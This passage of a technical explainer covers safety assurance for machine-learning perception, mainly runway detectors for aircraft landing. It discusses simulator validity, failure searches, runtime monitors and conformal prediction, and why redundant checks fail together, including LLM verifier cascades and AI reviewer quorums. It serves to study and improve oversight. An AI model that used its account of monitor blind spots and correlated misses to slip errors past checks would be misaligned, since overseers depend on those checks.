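Errors in the assumed frequency of events also matter. In some of the failures that Lee and colleagues found, one aircraft suddenly accelerated towards another as they were about to pass. The simulator left out the earlier warning of nearby traffic that real pilots would have received, so these failures are even rarer than the simulation indicated. In importance sampling, such an error directly biases the estimated failure rate. If haze occurs on 2% of approaches instead of 1%, the camera in the example misses the runway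 on 0.0014 of all approaches and no longer meets its target.

Developers can compare a simulator with records of real events. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares generated and real crashes across sixteen types and finds that its simulator matches the real mix more closely than competing methods do. Liu and colleagues found that their simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan records. Some of this agreement comes from tuning, because they had adjusted the frequency of simulated human mistakes to bring the mix of crashes closer to real statistics, as they explain in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026). The comparison also concerns crashes between human drivers, who may behave differently around an automated car.

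Comparison with physical tests provides more independent evidence. Engineers can run the same scenarios on a track and in the simulator, then compare distances, braking times and whether a collision occurred. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) lists checking the simulation tools as one purpose of flight tests during development. Cost and safety limit these flights to a small number of encounters in which the aircraft always stay safely apart. They therefore cannot directly check the simulator in the most dangerous encounters, where its results matter most.

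### Failures that the search misses

A search finds only the kinds of failure that its score measures. Suppose the score for a landing camera is the distance between the detected corners and the true corners of the runway in view. If the camera detects a parallel runway instead of the intended one, the search will never count this as a failure, because the corners are correct for the runway in view. The hazard analysis therefore has to include a score for each hazard.

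Even with a suitable score, the search can keep finding the same kind of failure. Warner and colleagues found collisions with adaptive stress testing, but these tended to follow a single pattern. They also trained a model to generate increasingly dangerous noise. This method produced only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and involved more probable noise. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. The researchers attributed the other five to the planner.

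Coverage measures are meant to show how much of the scenario space a search has explored. In *WM-Cov*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose checking which of the requested scenarios the simulator actually produced and which of those were realistic. Testers would then remove duplicates and count the distinct failures that remain. If further runs add no new kinds of scenario or failure, testers have a case for stopping. But the measure covers only the features that somebody chose to describe, such as speed or distance. Measures based on which neurons a test activates avoid this choice, but Bensalem and colleagues warn that these measures may be unrelated to the property under test.

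Liu and colleagues state the assumption behind coverage explicitly, that a car that passes one test would probably also pass similar ones. They space the tests more closely where the situation is more dangerous. In their example of a car cutting in, they set the probability of a hidden failure near a passed test to zero. This may be reasonable for a planner that responds smoothly to speed and distance. A network that processes images can produce different outputs for two nearly identical inputs, so its developer would need evidence for the assumption.

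Fixing the failures a search finds may leave similar ones in place. Warner and colleagues applied their trained search to cut-ins 5 metres longer and 5 metres shorter than the original, and the truck collided in all 100 runs of each. A fix that worked only at the original distance would not have prevented these collisions. If engineers retrain a network on a failing case, the network's later success on that case is also weak evidence that they have fixed the wider problem.

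The usual remedy is to search again after each fix. Lee and colleagues developed a version of the search that runs two systems side by side and looks for scenarios in which only one fails. They compared ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it was due to replace, in 2,700 encounters. The search found near mid-air collisions that occurred only with ACAS X in 10 encounters and only with TCAS in 22. Comparing the old and new versions of a network in the same way can reveal failures that a fix has introduced.

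If a fresh search finds nothing, developers need to know how likely it was to find a failure if one existed. They can measure this by running the same search several times on the old version, which has a known failure. If the search finds that failure in 9 out of 10 runs but finds nothing in the new version, this is reasonable evidence that the fix removed it. It is much weaker evidence about failures that are rarer or of a different kind.

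## Experiments on monitors that reject doubtful outputs

Even a thorough search before release misses some failures, so a deployed network will sometimes be wrong on an untested input. A monitor has to detect these errors without access to the correct answers, but researchers can measure how well it does this on inputs with known answers.

### Three types of monitor

Dario and colleagues classify monitors by what they examine. An ODD monitor compares the operating conditions with written limits, such as a range of descent angles. It often needs other sensors, because an image doesn't show all of these conditions, but its rules are explicit enough for engineers to verify as they would conventional software.

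A novelty monitor, usually called an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, checks whether the input resembles the training data. Nobody can write an exact rule for resemblance between images, so these monitors rely on statistics or on a second learned model.

A scope monitor checks for signs of error inside the network or in its output. These include unusual internal values, low confidence, disagreement between several networks, and implausible outputs, such as a runway that disappears for one image and then returns. The monitor is named after the "model scope", the set of inputs for which the network's output is correct.

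*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic-sign recognition to show why one type of monitor may not be enough. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain (ODD) of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training data may contain only a few pictures of it, so a novelty monitor might detect it. A network can also fail to learn a sign because of its training settings. That sign does not look novel, so only a scope monitor is likely to help.

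EASA's guidance also distinguishes three things to monitor: the input, the output and the network's internal representation of the situation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor for the internal representation. It would reject an output if the features that the network normally relies on were absent. The paper calls inputs that fail this check "out of model scope" even if the network's output is correct. This differs from the definition above.

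### Confidence scores and calibration

Most detectors attach a confidence score to each output. For a runway detector, this can be the estimated probability that a box contains an object, multiplied by the probability that the object is a runway. The simplest scope monitor rejects outputs with a score below a threshold.

According to *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, these raw scores are often poorly calibrated, meaning they overstate or understate the true uncertainty. A useful score must also differ between easy and difficult images. A detector that is right on 95% of images and reports 95% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its errors from its correct outputs.

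Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate among accepted outputs but also reduces how many the monitor accepts. The table shows an invented example in which the detector gets 500 of 10,000 images wrong.

| Lowest score accepted | Images accepted | Errors among them | Error rate among accepted | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10,000 | 500 | 5.0% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 9,000 | 250 | 2.8% | 750 |
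| 0.9 | 6,000 | 60 | 1.0% | 3,560 |
| 0.99 | 2,000 | 16 | 0.8% | 7,516 |

Raising the confidence threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 removes 44 errors but also rejects 3,956 correct outputs. The detector assigns high confidence to the 16 remaining errors, so a confidence threshold is a poor way to remove them. Errors made with high confidence also make the cost rule for escalation less reliable.

### Conformal prediction

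Conformal prediction adds a margin to a network's output, without retraining the network, so that the result contains the true value with a chosen probability. In a landing system, the detector first draws a box around the runway, and a second stage searches inside the box for the corners. The box should enclose the whole runway because the position estimate becomes unreliable with fewer than three visible corners.

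Take only the left side of the box. The engineer collects $n$ calibration images that played no part in training, and records how far the left side would have to move outwards in each to include the runway's true left edge. The engineer then sorts these distances and uses the $k$-th smallest as the margin for new images, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and $\alpha$ is the accepted probability of error. With 99 calibration images and $\alpha = 10\%$, the margin is the 90th smallest distance. Ignoring ties, the distance needed for a new image is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the margin. In general, if $C(x)$ is the widened output for input $x$ and $y$ is the true value, the guarantee is

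$$\Pr\big(y \in C(x)\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

This holds for any network, although a poor network needs a wide margin. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection* uses a Bonferroni correction to cover all four sides of the box together, dividing the accepted error among them.

The guarantee requires the new image to be exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that every order of the combined set is equally likely. Images drawn at random from the same set of flights meet this condition, but images from a new airport may not.

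The guarantee is also only an average over all approaches. If 10% of approaches are hazy, the box could enclose the runway on 94.4% of clear approaches and only 50% of hazy ones, and still achieve 90% overall. Strict targets need a lot of data, because the formula gives a finite margin only if $n$ is at least $1/\alpha - 1$. An error probability of 1 in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 calibration images for each side.

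If conditions shift, the guarantee no longer applies, and the calculation does not reveal this. Hodge and colleagues describe one common kind of shift, covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input does not. Causes include a worn camera mounting that vibrates and more fog than the designers expected. Engineers can recalibrate with images from the new conditions, or use an ODD monitor to exclude those conditions, provided the monitor can detect them.

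The same method can set a monitor's threshold. If engineers calibrate on correct outputs alone, they can limit the false alarm rate to, say, 5%, but this does not limit the miss rate. Thresholds set by simpler methods also depend on new data resembling the data used to set them. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) chose a threshold for a robot monitor that should have given 5% false alarms, but the rate averaged 26.5% on held-out tasks.

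### Three monitors on one runway detector

In April 2026, Dario and colleagues published a study that applied all three types of monitor to the same runway detector. The synthetic images came from LARD, a public collection whose creators made them with Google Earth Studio. The researchers used 6,410 images for training and 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. They separated the two sets by runway to keep near copies of the training images out of the validation set.

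The detector was YOLOv5-n, a small network designed for speed. A detected box counted as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the area the two boxes covered together. The usual requirement is 50%, so some of the study's errors are boxes that were only moderately out of place. An image counted as wrong if it contained a missed runway or a false detection.

The monitors worked in sequence:

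- The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and orientation with the written limits. In flight, this information could come from GPS and inertial sensors. In the test it came from the dataset's records.
- The novelty monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are) and number of edges. It rejected the image if any of these was extreme by the standards of the training set, for example in the outermost 1%.
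- The scope monitor used values from the last layer before the network's output. The researchers collected these values for correct detections in the training set, grouped them and drew the smallest possible box around each group. The monitor rejected detections whose values fell outside all the boxes.

The study took its three measures from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. Let $f(x_i)$ be the detector's output for image $i$, $y_i$ the right answer, and $m(x_i)$ equal to 1 if the monitor rejects and 0 if it accepts. The notation $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ means 1 if the conditions in the brackets hold and 0 otherwise. Then

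$$\text{Safety gain} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \ne y_i,\; m(x_i)=1]$$

$$\text{Residual hazard} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \ne y_i,\; m(x_i)=0]$$

$$\text{Availability cost} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i,\; m(x_i)=1]$$

Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost are all shares of the total number of images. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the detector's error rate, so the monitor's miss rate is the residual hazard divided by that error rate. Its false alarm rate is the availability cost divided by the share of images that the detector gets right.

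The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. The last column below follows from the published figures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of rejected images that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| Novelty | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| ODD and novelty | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 21% |
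| ODD and scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% |
| Novelty and scope | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 26% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

With all three monitors, residual hazard fell from 0.202 to 0.105, and 0.311 of all images were correct but rejected. The monitors therefore caught about half of the errors and rejected about two fifths of the correct outputs.

Random rejection would have done almost as well as the three monitors, which together rejected 40.8% of the images. Rejecting the same share at random would have given an average residual hazard of 0.120 and an availability cost of 0.326. The detector was wrong on 17.7% of the images that the monitors accepted, compared with 20.2% of all images. Only the scope monitor rejected errors at a rate much higher than chance.

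This comparison slightly undervalues the ODD monitor, which is meant to enforce the limits within which the safety evidence applies. It should reject an image outside those limits even if the detector is right. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors found partly different errors, so each added type increased the safety gain. They also conclude that the availability is too low for safety-critical use.

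### The same monitors on corrupted images

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues added brightness, defocus blur, frosted-glass blur, fog or random noise to every test image, each at three strengths. They left out the ODD monitor because the corruptions did not change the position data. The table gives five of the fifteen cases.

| Corruption | Error rate without monitor | Novelty: residual hazard | Novelty: availability cost | Scope: residual hazard | Scope: availability cost |
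|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak fog | 0.242 | 0.153 | 0.311 | 0.192 | 0.076 |
| Strong fog | 0.293 | 0.012 | 0.666 | 0.213 | 0.090 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.327 | 0.134 | 0.326 | 0.108 |
| Weak noise | 0.319 | 0.000 | 0.679 | 0.280 | 0.114 |
| Strong noise | 0.816 | 0.000 | 0.184 | 0.769 | 0.085 |

The novelty monitor eliminated residual hazard under weak noise, but it rejected 99.8% of the images to do so, including nearly all of the 68% that the detector got right. In strong fog it rejected 95%. Dario and colleagues consider such rates acceptable because these corruptions are rare in practice. That is reasonable for a faulty sensor, but fog is common at some airports, and crews there would lose the aid on many approaches where it still worked.

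Frosted blur had the opposite effect. At medium strength, the novelty monitor rejected 19% of the images, about the same as without corruption, and missed 85% of the errors. The blur evidently changed little in the four properties the monitor measures. Under strong noise, the scope monitor caught only 6% of the errors. It depends on the network's internal values, which the noise also disturbs, so Dario and colleagues recommend first using the novelty monitor to filter out clearly abnormal images.

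### Why unfamiliar inputs and errors are different

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should judge monitors by how well they catch the network's errors rather than how well they recognise unfamiliar inputs, because a network can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one.

It is also unclear at what point inputs become unfamiliar. One network in the study classified 93.7% of ordinary small photographs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as their brightness was increased in three steps. Any of these steps could serve as the boundary, but the choice does not change which classifications are wrong.

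Guérin and colleagues then tested how much a perfect novelty monitor would help. They combined three sets of ordinary images with images of new kinds of object, altered images and adversarial images (deliberately changed to cause errors). They tested two networks on each of the 27 resulting test sets. Because they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a monitor that rejected exactly those.

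Even with new kinds of object, which the network could only misclassify, this perfect monitor missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. It missed a larger share with altered and adversarial images. All the missed errors were on familiar images. It also rejected many altered images that the network had classified correctly.

These miss rates depend on the share of unfamiliar images in the test, which may be far higher than in service. If 1% of inputs in service are new kinds of object, all of which the network gets wrong, and it is also wrong on 5% of the rest, then errors make up 5.95% of all inputs. Familiar inputs account for 4.95 percentage points of that, so even a perfect novelty monitor would miss 83% of the errors.

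The choice of test also changed how six existing monitors compared with one another. Guérin and colleagues found that monitors that learn from the training data improve slightly if they leave out the training images that the network gets wrong. For one scope monitor, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% with almost no change in the share of rejections that were errors. Dario and colleagues used the same technique in their runway study.

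### A monitor for missed people

In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor directly on a detector's failures. They labelled an image unsafe if the detector missed at least one person in it. The monitor compares the detector's internal values with a description of the image from DINO, a general-purpose vision network. It learns to make the two agree on safe images and disagree on unsafe ones.

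The test used 2,693 everyday photographs containing 10,777 people, of whom the detector found 64.3%. With the monitor set to a false alarm rate of 5%, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted. Three novelty monitors based on the detector's internal values reached only 65.1% to 65.5%, which supports Guérin's distinction between unfamiliar inputs and errors. However, the comparison favours the new monitor because it was trained on examples of failures and the novelty monitors were not. A simpler monitor that was also trained on failures reached 69.1%.

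The 84.5% leaves out everyone in the rejected images, so it doesn't mean that the system found more people. A car still has to avoid the people in the images it rejects.

The gain was much smaller on unfamiliar images. In photographs with rain, snow or fog, the share of people found among accepted images rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, which also included cartoons, sketches and tattoos, the average rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both familiar and new kinds of image, but its results table contradicts this. Zimmermann and colleagues kept the original threshold for the new images, as a system without labels for them would have to. The monitor also requires a second large network to run alongside the detector, and they leave the resulting delay for future work.

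### Predicted uncertainty in a landing system

The landing system that Valentin and colleagues built in 2025 predicts the position of each of the four runway corners, along with an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation in pixels. Training penalises large errors with small predicted uncertainties, but it also penalises unnecessarily large uncertainties. On the validation images, the typical standard deviation was about 1 pixel. The predicted uncertainties were slightly too small, and the researchers suggest increasing them by about 20%.

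The monitor adapts a method that GPS receivers use to detect a faulty satellite signal. It finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four corners, calculates where the corners should then appear, and compares these points with the network's predictions. In simplified form, the test statistic is

$$s = \sum_{j=1}^{8} \left(\frac{r_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^2$$

where $r_j$ is the difference in one coordinate and $\sigma_j$ is its stated uncertainty. There are eight coordinates, two for each corner. Fitting the aircraft's position and orientation uses up six of them, leaving two for checking consistency. If the stated uncertainties are right and the errors are independent and normally distributed, $s$ exceeds a threshold $t$ with probability $e^{-t/2}$. A false alarm rate of 1% therefore needs a threshold of about 9.2. If the real errors are 20% larger than stated, $s$ is 44%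 larger and the false alarm rate rises to about 4%. Overstated uncertainties would cause more misses instead.

In one image, the network had placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. Valentin and colleagues simulated this error across the validation images and found that the resulting values of $s$ were clearly separate from those for the original predictions. This shows that the monitor can detect a large error that distorts the runway's shape. The experiment doesn't establish the monitor's miss rate for the errors the network makes in practice, which may be smaller or of a different kind.

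The monitor also can't detect errors that look like a change in the aircraft's position. If all four corners shift together in that way, some wrong position fits them perfectly and $s$ stays small. The researchers warn that the method gets worse as errors in different corners become more correlated. They also split their images at random instead of keeping each runway's images in one set, so the validation images may have been easier than those from a new airport.

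### Credit for elapsed time

A monitor can score well on some tests by using only the elapsed time. In a typical test of a robot monitor, a run ends when the robot succeeds or reaches a time limit, and an alarm at any point in a failed run counts as a detection. If every success takes less than 30 seconds and every failure lasts 60, an alarm that always goes off at 30 seconds gets a perfect score without observing the robot.

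*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) applied the same calibration and alarm procedure to a clock and to several published monitors, including FIPER, which combines the novelty of the camera image with uncertainty about the robot's next actions. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes without a false alarm. Guessing scores 0.5.

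| Task | FIPER, whole run | Clock, whole run | FIPER, after a quarter of the maximum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.547 |
| Stacking | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.601 |
| PushT | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.533 |
| Pretzel | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.669 |
| PushChair | 0.969 | 1.000 | Too few runs |

The last column includes only runs still in progress at that time and alarms raised by then. A monitor based only on elapsed time would score exactly 0.5 there, since it could not distinguish between those runs. FIPER scored higher than that on some tasks, so it detected something besides elapsed time, but much less than its whole-run scores suggested.

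The highest balanced accuracy that any clock can reach is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \max_{\tau}\,[F_S(\tau) - F_F(\tau)]\right)$$

where $F_S(\tau)$ and $F_F(\tau)$ are the shares of successful and failed runs that have ended by step $\tau$. This limit was at least 0.76 in 21 of 25 published sets of runs. Li and colleagues confirmed the cause with 816 new runs. The clock scored 0.500 when all runs lasted equally long and 0.965 when successful runs stopped at success.

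Time-weighted accuracy, which gives less credit for later alarms, reduces the problem. By that measure, the calibrated clock never did significantly better than FIPER, although the best possible clock would have beaten it on two tasks. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses a balanced version of this measure and reports 0.701 for its monitor against 0.622 for the best competitor in one setting. However, the monitor is trained on a risk value that rises steadily from 0 to 1 during each failed run, so it can partly learn to estimate how long a run has lasted. Comparing it with a clock would show how much this contributes to its score.

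A robot should have a timer, since elapsed time is legitimate information. Because a timer is simple, a camera-based monitor has to be justified by what it adds. In 1,248 test runs, Li and colleagues measured how often a monitor ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one. Adding camera images to data on the robot's state and actions raised this rate by 0.35 percentage points, well below the 2-point gain they had decided in advance would be useful.

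### What a fair test looks like

Li and colleagues recommend that researchers state when runs end, report the best score a clock could achieve, and put a clock through the same procedure as the monitor. They also recommend comparing runs at fixed times and choosing the monitor's settings on data outside the final test. When they chose FIPER's settings on separate runs, its time-weighted accuracy fell by 0.040 on average.

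For monitors that judge single images, a similar baseline is to reject the same fraction of images at random. This comparison would have shown immediately how little the combined runway monitors improved on chance.

A test should also measure the effects of the alarms. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes simulations that replay the same scenarios with and without the monitor. Researchers can then count the dangerous events the monitor prevented and its unnecessary interventions.

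Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated whether stopping and restarting a robot after each alarm would save time overall. They assumed that a restart takes ten times as long as a typical successful run. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would then save time only if its false alarm rate was below 2.0% to 3.3% in their two main settings. A real monitor, which raised an alarm when the arm stopped making progress, detected 88% of failures in one of these settings. Because its alarms came late, it needed a false alarm rate below 1.0% to save time, but its actual rate was 7.25%. Using it took more time than having no monitor, even when they reduced the restart time to twice that of a typical run.

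A comparable test for the landing camera would replay whole approaches, because the safety targets apply to approaches rather than single images. The test would use new airports, the network's actual errors and the weather pilots encounter. It would count the approaches in which wrong guidance reached the crew and those in which the crew lost correct guidance.

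## Adding independent checks, and whether they fail together

The three runway monitors together left a residual hazard of 0.105, or undetected errors on 10.5% of the test images. If the safety analysis allows only 0.01, the developer needs another check that misses at most 0.01 / 0.105, or 9.5%, of the remaining errors. A check that catches 90% of all the detector's errors may not be enough, because errors that three monitors missed may be harder to catch.

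Adding more monitors like the existing ones would not be practical. Each missed about 79% of errors on average, so closing the gap would take ten more, even if each new one caught the usual share of the remaining errors. If their false alarm rates were also similar, the system would then accept a correct output on only about 9% of images, compared with 49% now. The developer needs one much better check, and has to know whether it will fail on the same images as the others.

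### The product rule

Two checks are independent if knowing that one has missed an error doesn't change the chance that the other misses it too. The miss rates of independent checks multiply. For a component with error rate $p$ and checks with miss rates $m_1, \dots, m_k$,

$$\text{Residual hazard} = p \times m_1 \times m_2 \times \dots \times m_k$$

The figures that Dario and colleagues published make it possible to try this rule. The detector's error rate was 0.202. The ODD monitor missed 0.156 / 0.202, or 77.2%, of the errors. The novelty monitor missed 79.7% and the scope monitor 80.2%. Multiplying all four numbers gives 0.100, close to the measured 0.105. Dario and colleagues did not make this comparison themselves, but it also works for each pair of monitors:

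| Monitors | Residual hazard predicted by the product rule | Residual hazard measured |
|---|---|---|
| ODD and novelty | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| ODD and scope | 0.125 | 0.127 |
| Novelty and scope | 0.129 | 0.131 |
| All three | 0.100 | 0.105 |

With all three monitors, the gap is about 12 of the 2,212 images, which could be due to chance. If the monitors had caught entirely different errors, the residual hazard would have been 0.075. If the novelty and scope monitors had caught only errors that the ODD monitor also caught, it would have been 0.156. The measured value is much closer to the value expected under independence than to either of these extremes.

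The rule also works on the corrupted images. In the nine cases where the novelty monitor missed any errors, its prediction for the novelty and scope monitors together is within 0.006 of the measured value. But the corrupted images are altered copies of the same synthetic images, and results from one data set and one detector cannot show that the monitors are independent elsewhere.

Weak monitors are also an easy test of the rule, because the result depends more on shared misses when the checks are better. If two good checks each miss 1% of errors and their misses are independent, 0.01% of errors get past both. If half of each check's misses are shared, 0.5% get past both, which is 50 times as many.

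### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several checks fail together because they share a weakness. They have looked for such failures in ordinary software since the 1980s, when N-version programming was a popular proposal for critical systems. In this approach, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system runs them all and uses the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depended on the programs failing independently.

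*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of that assumption. Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a program that decides, from radar reflections, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a well-tested reference program.

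Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Programs from both universities shared faults, several of which came from mistakes in geometry. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is zero or 180 degrees, but some programmers handled only one of these cases. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another to fail 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those tests.

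Knight and Leveson concluded only that a system with multiple versions may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that multiple versions are useless. How the system combines the answers also matters. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs stayed too far apart. Two programs that are wrong in different ways then do no harm beyond the loss of the function. Knight and Leveson counted every joint failure in their experiment, including those where the programs gave different wrong answers.

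Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. Of these 48, 27 never failed in the million-test run. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

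Geometry again caused many of the failures. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs tested this by calculating the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points lie almost in a line, that circle can be far larger than the smallest one that contains them. Programs from different tools and in different languages made this mistake. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs had failures, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

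Ron and colleagues tested every possible group of three programs and found that voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged 173 failures. No group of three failed on more than 419 tests, so voting removed the worst individual faults, but it could not remove a mistake that two of the three programs shared.

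### Some inputs are harder than others

Eckhardt and Lee explained in 1985 why separately written programs tend to fail together. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a program from a randomly chosen team fails on input $x$. The teams work separately, so for any particular input the chance that two programs both fail is $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all inputs gives

$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

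The term $(E[\theta])^2$ is the product rule's prediction. The variance of $\theta$ measures how much the difficulty differs between inputs. It can't be negative, so joint failures are at least as common as the product rule predicts, and they match it only if every input is equally difficult. Even if the teams are completely independent, their programs may not fail independently.

Littlewood and Miller extended the argument in 1989 to programs that teams develop by different methods. If methods $A$ and $B$ have difficulty functions $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, then

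$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive if both methods tend to fail on the same inputs. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and both methods then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This is the argument for choosing different methods instead of hiring a second team to use the same one.

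An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose 90% of a detector's errors occur in clear air and 10% in haze. Two separately developed camera monitors both do badly in haze. A radar monitor has the same overall miss rate, but haze hardly affects it.

| Check | Errors missed in clear air | Errors missed in haze | All errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One camera monitor | 1% | 50% | 5.9% |
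| The radar monitor | 6.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% |
| Both camera monitors | 0.01% | 25% | 2.5% |
| One camera monitor and the radar monitor | 0.065% | 0.25% | 0.08% |

The product rule predicts that either pair will miss 0.35% of errors. The two camera monitors together miss seven times as many, while the camera and radar monitors together miss less than a quarter as many. On its own, the radar monitor is no better than a second camera monitor, and it is worse in clear air.

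The same reasoning applies to a component and the monitor that checks it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes language models that write software and others that test it. If both kinds were trained on the same public code, the testing models may miss flaws that the writing models introduce, because those flaws resemble normal code in the training data. Similarly, haze can both cause a runway detector's error and stop the monitor from detecting it. The monitor's average miss rate over all conditions would then be too optimistic.

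### Errors that survive one check

Differences in how hard errors are to catch matter more as checks are added in series, because each check removes the easier errors and leaves a harder mix for the next. Han (2026) works out the consequences for a language model whose answers must pass several checks in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*.

Each wrong answer has its own probability $\alpha$ of passing a check, and $\alpha$ varies from one wrong answer to another. Given $\alpha$, the verdicts are independent, so the answer passes $k$ checks with probability $\alpha^k$. If a share $p_0$ of the original answers is correct and the checks never reject a correct one, the share of correct answers among those that pass every check is

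$$r_k = \frac{p_0}{p_0 + (1-p_0)\,E[\alpha^k]}$$

Assuming independence means replacing $E[\alpha^k]$ with $(E[\alpha])^k$, which is smaller whenever $\alpha$ varies. In Han's example, half of the original answers are correct, a check misses 30% of errors on average, and the correlation between two verdicts on the same error is 0.3. The last column below follows from the distribution Han assumes.

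| Number of checks | Correct answers among those accepted, if independent | Correct answers among those accepted, with correlation | Share of errors reaching the last check that it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 51% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 62% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 74% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 86% |

Five checks give 99.8% reliability if they fail independently, but 95.3% under the correlated model. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is therefore about 20 times what independence predicts. The fifth check is as good as the first, but it misses 74% of the errors that reach it because the first four have already removed most of those it could have caught.

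Some errors may be invisible to every check of a given type. If the checks never catch a share $s$ of the errors, then however many of them the developer adds, reliability cannot exceed

$$r_\infty = \frac{p_0}{p_0 + (1-p_0)\,s}$$

With half of the answers correct and $s$ = 10%, the ceiling is 91%. The same reasoning can rule out a plan for the runway detector. If 10% of the errors that remain after the three monitors cannot be detected by a new family of checks, the residual hazard cannot fall below 0.0105, which is above the target of 0.01.

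Extra checks can reduce reliability when they also reject correct answers. In another of Han's examples, a check accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. Reliability rises to 78.7% with five checks but falls to 62% with twenty. By then, the checks nearly always accept the wrong answers that remain, but they still reject correct ones.

Han's experiments each use 4,000 simulated cases and no real data. They show that the method can recover a known correlation from simulated verdicts, but they don't measure how large the correlation is for real checks. Some evidence suggests it can be large. Han cites Tsui (2025), who found that 14 openly available language models failed to notice 64.5% of their own errors on average, although they caught the same errors when someone else appeared to have made them.

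### What makes a check different

Checks may fail together even if they use different models. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) analyse groups of AI reviewers that approve changes to computer systems. Suppose a change needs approval from three of five reviewers, and three of them read the same out-of-date measurements. That one fault can produce a wrong approval, even if the three reviewers are different models. Adding reviewers doesn't help if three votes are still enough, because the same three can approve the change.

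He and Yu propose counting the smallest number of separate faults that could affect enough reviewers to approve a change. In the example, that number is one. Their evidence is proofs and simulations. The count covers only faults included in the model, and if engineers later discover another shared source, it can only stay the same or fall.

For a landing camera, a developer can ask what each proposed check would still share with the detector:

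| Proposed check | What is different | What could still cause a joint failure |
|---|---|---|
| A second network trained on the same images | Random choices made during training | Camera, training images, labels, weather |
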